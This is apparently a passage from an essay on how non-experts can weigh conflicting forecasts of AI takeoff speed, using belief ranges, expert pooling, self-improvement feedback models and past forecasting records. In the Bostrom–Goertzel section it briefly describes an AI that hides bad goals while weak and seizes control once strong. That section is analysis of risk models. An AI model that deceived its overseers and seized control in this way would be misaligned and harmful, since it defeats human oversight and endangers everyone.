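Keeping a range of forecasts could be used to justify inaction. Under the most permissive rule Greaves considers, an action is acceptable unless every member of the committee agrees that some particular alternative is better. Buying the $1 billion plan and doing nothing are then both acceptable. Under a stricter rule, an action is acceptable only if no member prefers an alternative, which would rule out both. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether either is acceptable. Greaves finds the third rule the most promising description of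 how cluelessness feels, though an official couldn't use it to decide what to do.

The problem affects more than emergency plans. Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness" argues that the permissive rule, known as maximality, combined with deep uncertainty about the indirect effects of our actions, conflicts with many of the priorities proposed in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

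Supporters of ranges reply that a theory should not produce a verdict when the evidence doesn't support one. The permissive rule also doesn't favor doing nothing over acting, so an official who cites the range as a reason to wait is adding his own preference. The committee does agree on some measures, such as the $100 million plan.

In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga raised a harder problem. In a version of his example, one contract loses $10 if takeoff is fast and pays $15 if it is slow. Another loses $10 if takeoff is slow and pays $15 if it is fast. With a range from 10% to 90%, each contract has an expected value somewhere between −$7.50 and $12.50, so the permissive rule lets our outsider refuse each one when it is offered. But buying both would have guaranteed her $5. Other philosophers found a rule for ranges that forbids refusing both, which Elga acknowledged, but it has strange results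 in other cases. If she knows that both contracts are coming, she might do better to consider them together, because every member of her committee prefers the pair to nothing.

Another objection is that someone with a range may be unable to learn. If our outsider starts with everything from 0% to 100%, no ordinary evidence will narrow her range. Evidence never moves the probabilities at 0% and 100%, and other probabilities in her range always fill the space between them. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance, and pointed out that slightly narrower ranges don't have the problem. If she starts with a range from 10% to 90%, two independent pieces of evidence, each with a Bayes factor of 9, narrow it to between 90% and 99.9%.

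Her range narrows like this only if the committee members agree on what the evidence means. Suppose the member at 90% sees a new result as evidence for a fast takeoff, with a Bayes factor of 2, and the member at 10% sees it as equally strong evidence against one. Their probabilities move to about 95% and 5%, so her range widens.

A puzzle from Roger White shows that a precise credence can also spread into a range. Suppose an outsider's credence in a fast takeoff ranges from 10% to 90%. Someone who knows the future takes a fair coin and writes the true one of "takeoff will be fast" and "takeoff won't be fast" on the heads side, and the false one on the tails side. He hides which side is which and tosses the coin, and it lands with "takeoff will be fast" facing up. The outsider's credence in heads was 50% before the toss. She now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if takeoff will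 be fast, so her credence in heads should match her credence in a fast takeoff, which ranges from 10% to 90%. Her credence in heads would also have spread to that range if the other side had landed up, which makes it odd that she started at 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the credences of a group of people with different precise credences in a fast takeoff would spread out in the same way, and none of them would have reasoned badly.

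In practice, it is hard to decide where the range should end. If our outsider hears a third researcher say 0.1% and extends her range to include that forecast, the committee will no longer approve even the $100 million plan. Roussos cautiously recommends the arithmetic average, then finds that any pooling method hides value judgments, and offers a partial solution, the "confidence approach". A policymaker holds several ranges, one inside another, and uses a wider one when the stakes are higher. She might use 30% to 60% for a small purchase and 10% to 90% for a national plan. This keeps an extreme forecast from blocking every minor decision, but she is least likely to get a clear answer on the most important decisions.

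### Asking for the evidence on each side

Policymakers could also ask experts for two figures, Belief and Plausibility, instead of a single probability. Lohn (2026) illustrates them with a die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. You have seen three of the die's six faces, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. Plausibility is 4/6, the chance if all three hidden faces have stars. The gap between the two figures measures your ignorance. If the hidden faces resemble the ones you have seen, the chance is 1/3.

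An expert can describe a catastrophe in the same way by dividing 100% among the evidence for it, the evidence against it and ignorance. Plausibility is whatever the evidence against it leaves over. To get a probability, Lohn divides the evidence for by the total evidence on both sides. He applies this to two groups of forecasters, one sceptical about existential catastrophe from AI and one concerned about it, whose estimates were 0.1% and 25%. They could agree completely about the evidence for a catastrophe:

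| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

In this example, the groups' probabilities differ 250-fold only because the groups differ in how much they think they know about why a catastrophe won't happen. Nobody asked the real groups for these figures, and Lohn thinks they probably did disagree about the evidence for a catastrophe as well. His formula is also awkward because it would give a probability of 100% to an expert with 0.1% evidence for a catastrophe, none against it and 99.9% ignorance.

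Lohn describes two rules for combining independent experts, and they treat opposite forecasts very differently. Suppose one researcher gives a fast takeoff a 90% chance, another gives it 10%, and neither admits any ignorance. Multiplying their figures puts 9% on both being right that takeoff will be fast, 9% on both being right that it won't, and 82% on a conflict between them. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, giving a fast takeoff 50% with no ignorance. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the Belief is 9% and the Plausibility is 91%, a range about as wide as the gap between the two forecasts.

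Lohn says different rules can give strange and varied results, which he calls an important shortcoming. For experts who have read the same articles, he suggests a form of geometric pooling instead. His practical advice, which doesn't depend on any of these rules, is that policymakers should keep asking for probabilities but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. The answers would help our outsider distinguish a sceptic who has evidence against a fast takeoff from one who has merely seen no evidence for it.

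### Planning across a wide spread

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related case in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* about when AI will transform the world, which is a separate question from how fast takeoff will be. He argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people should leave everyone with a wide spread of possible dates. Anyone with a narrow spread is assuming that their peers almost never see things more clearly than they do.

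The experts' own forecasts already cover a wide range of dates. Ord cites Kokotajlo, a leading believer in early dates, who has forecast when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and the middle 80% of his forecast runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his middle 80% runs from three years away to a hundred. Ord thinks that if Kokotajlo summed up his forecast as "four years", almost everyone would hear "between three and five".

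Ord accepts using probabilities and even averaging them. He says we could do a lot worse than simply mixing the forecasts of three experts who disagree, including Kokotajlo, but he objects to reducing the resulting curve to one date and planning for that. A minister who hears that many dates are credible shouldn't pick the one he likes, any more than a mayor should ignore a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for AI arriving early, but he also defends projects that take years to produce results. A book might need five years to have an effect, but if there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

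Our outsider could ask both researchers for the same kind of forecast, with probabilities for how long takeoff will last. She would then see whether the alarmed researcher puts most of the 90% on weeks or on a year or two, and whether the sceptic expects five years or fifty.

Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to resolve, because he thinks it probably won't until events are already under way and only the bluntest responses remain. The warning applies even more strongly to takeoff speed, because if takeoff lasts only a few months, the first clear evidence that it is fast may come too late to carry out a plan.

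## Where the two sides part on takeoff, and what current evidence shows

Researchers who give opposite forecasts of takeoff may not be contradicting each other. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, in which the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently. Christiano represents the slow side in debates about takeoff, but many economists would call the growth he predicted an explosion.

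Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate four claims that people often run together:

| Claim | What it means |
|---|---|
| Feedback | AI helps to improve AI |
| Automatability | AI could make technical improvements as well as human researchers do, at the same cost |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up even if staff and computing power stop growing |
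| Intelligence explosion | Capability would become infinite in a finite time |

Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the next. The last is far stronger than GovAI's version of an intelligence explosion, which requires only that years of progress happen in months.

Forecasts that sound opposed can therefore both be right. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues also cite, experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in the effective computing power behind AI would triple by 2029. Clark's forecast is about whether AI development can be automated, while the study's forecasts are about how fast AI progress will be, so someone could accept both if they expect automated researchers to run into other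 limits.

### Bostrom and Goertzel, step by step

Breaking two experts' forecasts into steps can show where they disagree. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) does this for the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In its model, a catastrophe requires six events, and its probability is the product of their probabilities.

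| Step | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI is possible | 1 | 1 | |
| Someone builds it and it takes off | 1 | 1 | |
| Nobody contains it in time | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Its makers fail to give it safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| It fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| No other agent deters it | 1 | 1 | |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.10 | |

Bostrom worries that an AI with bad goals would behave well while it was weak and seize control once it was strong. Goertzel thinks such an AI would give itself away before it learned to deceive anyone. Bostrom also thinks it is much easier to give an AI a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, than humanlike values, while Goertzel thinks human values are only somewhat harder to learn than other concepts. Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has. Goertzel suggests that very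 intelligent minds may converge on the same values, though he concedes people might find some of the results abhorrent.

Baum and colleagues inferred the numbers from the two men's arguments, and neither man supplied them. The weights reflect the researchers' own view of who is right at each step. With those weights the risk is 25%, and with equal weights it is 26%. Averaging the two overall risk figures instead gives 31%.

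Baum and colleagues caution that they chose the figures with little effort and that some could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Both experts could be mistaken, in which case the risk could be almost anything. The steps also affect each other. For example, cutting an AI off from the outside world makes it easier to contain but may leave it with fewer chances to learn human values.

The model sets the probability of takeoff, meaning that someone builds a self-improving AI, to 1 for both Bostrom and Goertzel. Baum and colleagues did this for convenience and think the real probability is well below 1. If it were 10%, each total would fall to a tenth of its value, leaving Bostrom at 5% and Goertzel at 1%. That tenfold drop is larger than the fivefold difference between the two men. Their dispute here is about what happens after takeoff begins, so our outsider would be misreading it if they counted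 Bostrom as a vote for fast takeoff and Goertzel as a vote against it.

### Two routes to 9%

The opposite mistake is to overlook experts' disagreement about takeoff because their overall risk estimates match. Suppose Ada thinks a fast takeoff is 90% likely and would have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. Ben thinks a fast takeoff is 10% likely but would have a 90% chance of leading to catastrophe. Counting only catastrophes that result from a fast takeoff, both put the risk at 9%.

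A listener who averages Ada's and Ben's answers at each step gets a 50% chance of takeoff and a 50% chance of catastrophe after it. Multiplying these gives a 25% risk, nearly three times the 9% that each expert believes. The extra risk comes from mixing their answers in ways neither expert holds. Averaging by step gives equal weight to each expert's own pair of answers (9% each), Ada's takeoff with Ben's catastrophe (81%), and Ben's takeoff with Ada's catastrophe (1%), and these four average to 25%.

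The gap has a standard formula:

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

Here the difference is 25% − 16% = 9%. The covariance is negative because the expert who gives one step a higher probability gives the other a lower one. When one expert gives higher probabilities for every disputed step, as Bostrom does, the covariance is positive and averaging by step understates the risk, as mixing the respondents' answers did in "Dissolving AI Risk".

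The right figure depends on why each expert's two answers go together. Ben may think that only an unusually dangerous kind of system could take off quickly, which would make fast takeoffs both rare and deadly. His two answers then belong to one theory, and a listener who thinks either his theory or Ada's is correct should stay at 9%. But if skill at judging takeoff is unrelated to skill at judging catastrophe, and the listener can't tell which expert is better at either, she has no reason to keep each expert's answers together, and 25% is reasonable.

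The two methods also give different results when new evidence arrives. If a fast takeoff begins, the listener who averaged by step gives catastrophe a 50% chance. The listener who thought one of the two experts had the right theory will trust Ada more, because Ada expected the takeoff and Ben didn't. This listener now gives Ada's theory 90% and Ben's 10%, so her probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%. Someone who asked the experts only for their totals would have missed these differences.

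### When each gain produces a larger one

The takeoff step depends on whether each gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger or smaller gain after it. Good's argument that a better machine can design an even better one doesn't settle this, because the improvements could keep shrinking.

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition precisely. In their model, software efficiency measures how little computing power developers need to train an AI of a given ability. Let F be the percentage by which the output of new improvements rises when software efficiency rises by 1%, with staff and computing power held fixed:

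F = a + (b × c)

The term a measures how much past improvements directly make new ones easier or harder to find. The term b is the percentage rise in new improvements when AI becomes 1% more capable, and c is the percentage rise in capability when software becomes 1% more efficient. If F is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. If F is exactly 1, software efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, and if F is below 1, growth slows down.

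When F is constant, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−F) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next ones take:

| Doubling | F = 0.5 | F = 1 | F = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
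| Fifth | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |

If F stayed at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so F would have to fall at some point. People who expect an explosion think AI will go far beyond human ability before F falls, while sceptics think F will fall early or never exceed 1.

Several constraints could slow a takeoff, including the computing power available for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs used only 10%. A million artificial researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting, unless they could replace experiments with better thinking. Whitfill and Wu tried to use changes in relative prices to estimate how far labour can replace experiments in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

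AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. For example, if training had two parts that each used one unit of resources, and AI made one of them a hundred times more efficient, the total would fall from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency would not quite double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI's uneven abilities to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on whatever AI can't yet improve.

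They also think an acceleration could be confined to tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and much of mathematics. AI companies would then see very fast progress while the rest of the economy saw little. But more capable AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. This feedback loop could ease the limits on acceleration, though it takes longer than rewriting software.

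### Thorstad on sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case that the forces slowing AI progress will outweigh those speeding it up. His *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) argues against the claim that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers this claim extraordinary, so he gives it a low prior and asks for strong evidence.

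Thorstad rests much of his case on the history of research, which he compares to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent so much more on research. Thorstad thinks artificial researchers would face the same decline, because it comes from the problem rather than the people working on it.

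He adds that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If designers can speed up nine-tenths of a program but not the rest, it will never run more than ten times as fast. Physical limits are another obstacle. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and the chips containing them are hard to cool.

His remaining objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the things that produce it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

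But declining research productivity doesn't settle the matter, as Thorstad's own semiconductor example helps show. Doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew about eighteenfold. On a percentage basis, transistor counts grew roughly five times as fast as research effort. If each 1% gain in transistors had added even 0.2% to research effort, the feedback loop would have sustained itself. This didn't happen because chips didn't do research. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find while F still exceeds 1, provided the product does some of the research.

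The objection about linear gains depends on the choice of units. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. The feedback condition avoids this problem because changing the units of capability multiplies either b or c by some factor and divides the other by the same factor, so their product stays the same.

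Thorstad is more convincing about how long acceleration can last. He points out that a 1960 model fitted past world population growth and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Similarly, evidence that AI is now speeding up its own development wouldn't show that it could keep doing so through many more rounds of improvement.

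But the growth Thorstad rejects is much greater than some believers' arguments require. He has in mind machines that exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. AI could make years of progress in months and still fall far short of that, and a government might still have to respond within those months. Thorstad can reply that less powerful systems would be less able to cause an existential catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one from a smaller acceleration has to explain how it would happen.

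### How abnormal a technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical for a different reason. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will change the world over decades, as earlier technologies did, because people and institutions take a long time to adopt new tools. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies for the other side. Its writers expect recursive self-improvement to begin in the next two to ten years and call this their key disagreement with the essay, but they also describe the issue as "something of a sideshow" in the essay itself. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their case for slow impact would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

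The two teams are therefore partly answering different questions. Someone could accept both a fast takeoff in capability inside AI companies and Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow change in hospitals and courts. The teams mainly disagree about whether the effects of the resulting AI would be delayed until such institutions adopt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, most of which still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. AI Futures Project answers that the most aggressive adopters determine the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. For takeoff, the only adopters that matter are the AI companies, which use their own newest models and face little regulation.

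The teams also disagree about whether learning has a speed limit. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, whereas the program AlphaZero taught itself chess within hours. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to the danger of making mistakes on real roads, and they expect the same limit wherever AI has to experiment on people or organisations. AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It thinks self-driving cars took so long because current AI needs far more examples than people do, which may not be true of future AI.

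This reply shows that the limit isn't a law of nature, but it doesn't show that AI will soon learn as efficiently as a teenager. It also applies better to driving than to medicine or economic policy. A more efficient learner might need fewer drug trials, but each trial would still take as long as the drug takes to work.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more AI research produces proportionally more progress. They say the field has a history of herding around popular ideas. It neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past decade. They cite a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI Futures Project accepts that this could happen but sees no sign that it is slowing AI down.

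Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to take over AI research gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement begins. AI Futures Project says its forecast contains no such moment either, because a smooth curve can still become very steep. A smooth rise in automation therefore fits both forecasts, and the evidence that matters is how steep the rise is.

### The figures from 2026

The most direct evidence so far comes from Anthropic's reports about its own work. In September 2026, the company announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, AI leads or does large parts under close direction, but Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

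Anthropic reported these figures itself, and Claude helped produce them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude analyzed how staff and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each task was. A company that sells AI may want the figure to look high, and a model that rates work done by similar models may share their biases.

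Even an accurate index would need careful reading, because it counts the tasks above a threshold. If many kinds of work were just below the threshold in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all above it at once. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If 26% of the tasks in a project took no time and the others took as long as before, the project would run only about 1.35 times as fast.

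Our outsider needs to ask how much more likely such a rise would be if a fast takeoff were coming than if one weren't. Suppose she would have given it a 60% chance with a fast takeoff coming and a 40% chance otherwise, the two being close because both sides expected more automation. The Bayes factor is then 1.5. If she thinks slow progress would have produced so steep a rise only 20% of the time, the factor is 3.

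Anthropic has also estimated its overall pace. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. This estimate is also self-reported, though less flattering than the index. It slightly favours the sceptics, since a company already well into an explosion would presumably have at least doubled its pace. But most people who expect a fast takeoff don't think it has already happened. If the outsider would have expected this result 80% of the time with a fast takeoff on the way and 95% without one, the factor is 0.84.

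Anthropic's engineers gave a higher figure in a company survey, estimating that Claude made them four times as productive. The two figures may be compatible. If staff work takes half of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other half, making the staff four times as fast makes the project only 1.6 times as fast. The engineers may also be wrong. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that such surveys seldom get well-calibrated answers. The review, which covers an earlier Anthropic risk report, also criticises the report's argument for overlooking that research could speed up a great deal before AI automated all of it.

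One of the predicted bottlenecks has already appeared. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces code so fast that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic. Both sides would have predicted this. Sceptics expect one bottleneck after another, and believers expect AI to take over the reviewing as well, so this evidence barely favours either side until it is clear whether the constraint lasts.

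Our outsider moves from 20% to either 24% or 39%, depending on which of the two factors for the index she combines with the factor of 0.84 for the pace. Nearly all of the difference comes from how surprising she thinks the index would be to someone who expected slow progress. She should also discount the result because both pieces of evidence come from one company over a few months.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

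Cunningham and colleagues used figures like these to estimate whether the feedback condition holds today. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests of AI systems. They assumed that software efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, and estimated how much the index rises as developers add computing power. On these assumptions, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive.

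Cunningham and colleagues then compared two Claude models sixteen points apart, the older from February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over that period, as Anthropic's engineers claimed, it rose by about 9% per point. A rise of 15% per point would have required productivity to increase more than ninefold. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", and add that the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold rise would be only 4.4% per point.

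This is the best available attempt to measure the crux, but small changes to the inputs can reverse the result. The figure for software efficiency comes from a study of only one stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages are included. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total inputs were growing tenfold a year while efficiency only tripled, the threshold would be about 32%.

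An average over sixteen points can also hide a recent change. If the first doubling of productivity took twelve points and the second took four, the current rate would be 19% per point, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has probably been strengthening, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their estimate is therefore good evidence that no explosion was under way for most of the past two years, but weaker evidence about the next two.

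Companies could narrow this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour, and how quickly each part is growing. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend running AI for their own research.

### Why the data may look alike until late

Even good data might not separate the two sides in time. As Thorstad describes it, one of Bostrom's models has an AI's intelligence double in 7.5 months and become infinite after 18. In this model, outside researchers contribute a constant effort equal to the AI's own at the start, and each gain in intelligence I makes further gains easier:

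dI/dt = k × (1 + I) × I

An observer who measured the first doubling might reasonably expect steady exponential growth instead, with another doubling every 7.5 months. The two forecasts compare as follows:

| Month | Bostrom's model | Steady doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 7.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| 17 | 25 | 4.8 |
| 18 | infinite | 5.3 |

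The curves are almost identical for the first 7.5 months. At month twelve, with six months remaining, they differ by about 25%, a gap that an imprecise measure of capability could easily miss.

A slowdown is just as hard to foresee. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall because it sees no flattening in the curves so far. But on a standard S-shaped curve, a quantity that has reached a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90% of its original rate. Three more doublings at that rate would take it to 80% of the ceiling, so a trend can look steady until shortly before it ends.

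When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff in 2021, Christiano argued that companies compete to sell every advance, so a slightly worse but already very valuable AI would come before one that could transform the world. The economy would therefore visibly speed up first. Yudkowsky replied that a slightly worse AI might be worth little, just as brains slightly less capable than ours built no civilisations. He also expected regulation to keep AI out of much of the economy, so there might be no warning in the growth figures.

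Christiano pressed for a prediction that would distinguish his view from Yudkowsky's before a takeoff, and they struggled to find one. Yudkowsky's theory was mainly about what happens at the end, and it allowed for both smooth trends and sudden jumps before then, while Christiano's predicted smooth trends throughout.

A theory that allows for both smooth and jumpy progress should still become somewhat less probable each time progress is smooth. If a smooth year has an 80% chance on Christiano's view and 60% on Yudkowsky's, it multiplies the odds of a fast takeoff by a Bayes factor of 0.75. Five such years, treated as independent, would lower our outsider's probability of a fast takeoff from 20% to under 6%. But Yudkowsky could say that progress before a takeoff is likely to be either smooth throughout or jumpy throughout. If that holds on both views, five smooth years are no more informative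 than one, and her probability falls only to 16%. To choose between 6% and 16%, she would have to know how strongly the years before a fast takeoff are correlated, and nobody has observed a fast takeoff.

The two men eventually found a disagreement that would be settled within a few years. Their forecasts differed on how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

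## What past forecasts show about whom to trust

The olympiad disagreement ended in July 2025, earlier than either man had thought likely. It matters to an outsider because a record of past forecasts could give her a reason to trust one expert more than another, and weighting experts equally makes sense only while she has no such reason.

### What one medal is worth

Christiano posted both forecasts in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than a 16% chance that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025. A comment on a public forecasting question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, later set out terms for settling the bet. The AI had to exist before 15 July 2025 and solve enough of that year's problems, with no partial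 credit. A few days after that deadline, an OpenAI researcher announced a gold-level result from an experimental model. Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that the model had worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access.

If our outsider trusted the two men equally beforehand, she should now trust Yudkowsky about twice as much as Christiano, because he gave an AI winning gold at least twice the probability. Her weights move from 50–50 to 67–33. For two experts who put a fast takeoff at 90% and 10%, that shift would raise the weighted average from 50% to 63%. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1, which would have raised his weight to 52%. An expert who gives a dramatic event a low probability gains a little weight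 each time it fails to happen and loses a lot when it does happen.

She should probably shift her view of takeoff by less than this. Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That is also a Bayes factor of 2, but it concerns when AI arrives, not how fast it improves afterwards. An early medal is compatible with smooth progress that was faster than he expected, and a single result can be luck.

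### The 2022 tournament

The longest relevant record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Only about thirty of the experts specialised in AI. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% for extinction from AI come from this tournament.

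The participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in teams. They could win prizes for persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy. Since nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030, which rewards people for predicting what the other forecasters will say. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 2100:

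| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Top fifth of superforecasters | Top fifth of AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 2.13% | 12% | 1.82% | 3% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% | 0.088% | 0.24% |

"Top fifth" means the people with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts. They were less worried than their colleagues, which seems to favour the sceptics, but the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters scored better than the experts because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. Skill at predicting your peers' opinions may have little to do with being right about 2100.

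Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

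### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups underestimated AI. The institute compared the probabilities the groups had given to four results, three of which were scores on tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

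| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Bayes factor favouring the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The four factors multiply to about 65, so an outsider who began with equal weights would put 98% on the experts. That is far too much, because the four results have a common cause. Language models improved faster than nearly everyone expected, and anyone who foresaw this would have done well on all four questions. If she counts them as a single result of typical strength, the factor is 2.8 and her weight on the experts falls to 74%.

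Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on some other questions. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

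Different specialists answered the AI and climate questions, but both groups expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate technology. If experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own field whether or not it is coming, their forecasts of a fast takeoff are weaker evidence than their AI scores suggest. The four AI questions favour the experts, but the full set of questions gives a reason to weight experts and superforecasters equally. I would give more weight to the AI questions because they are closer to the subject, but four related results are weak evidence for preferring one group.

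The same report gives our outsider a reason not to rely on her own guess. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them around the third percentile. The report also gives some support for averaging, because the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual.

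Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This seriously limits the use of such records for judging forecasts of takeoff, because the no-change rule would look excellent every year until a takeoff began and then fail completely.

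### Accuracy and fear

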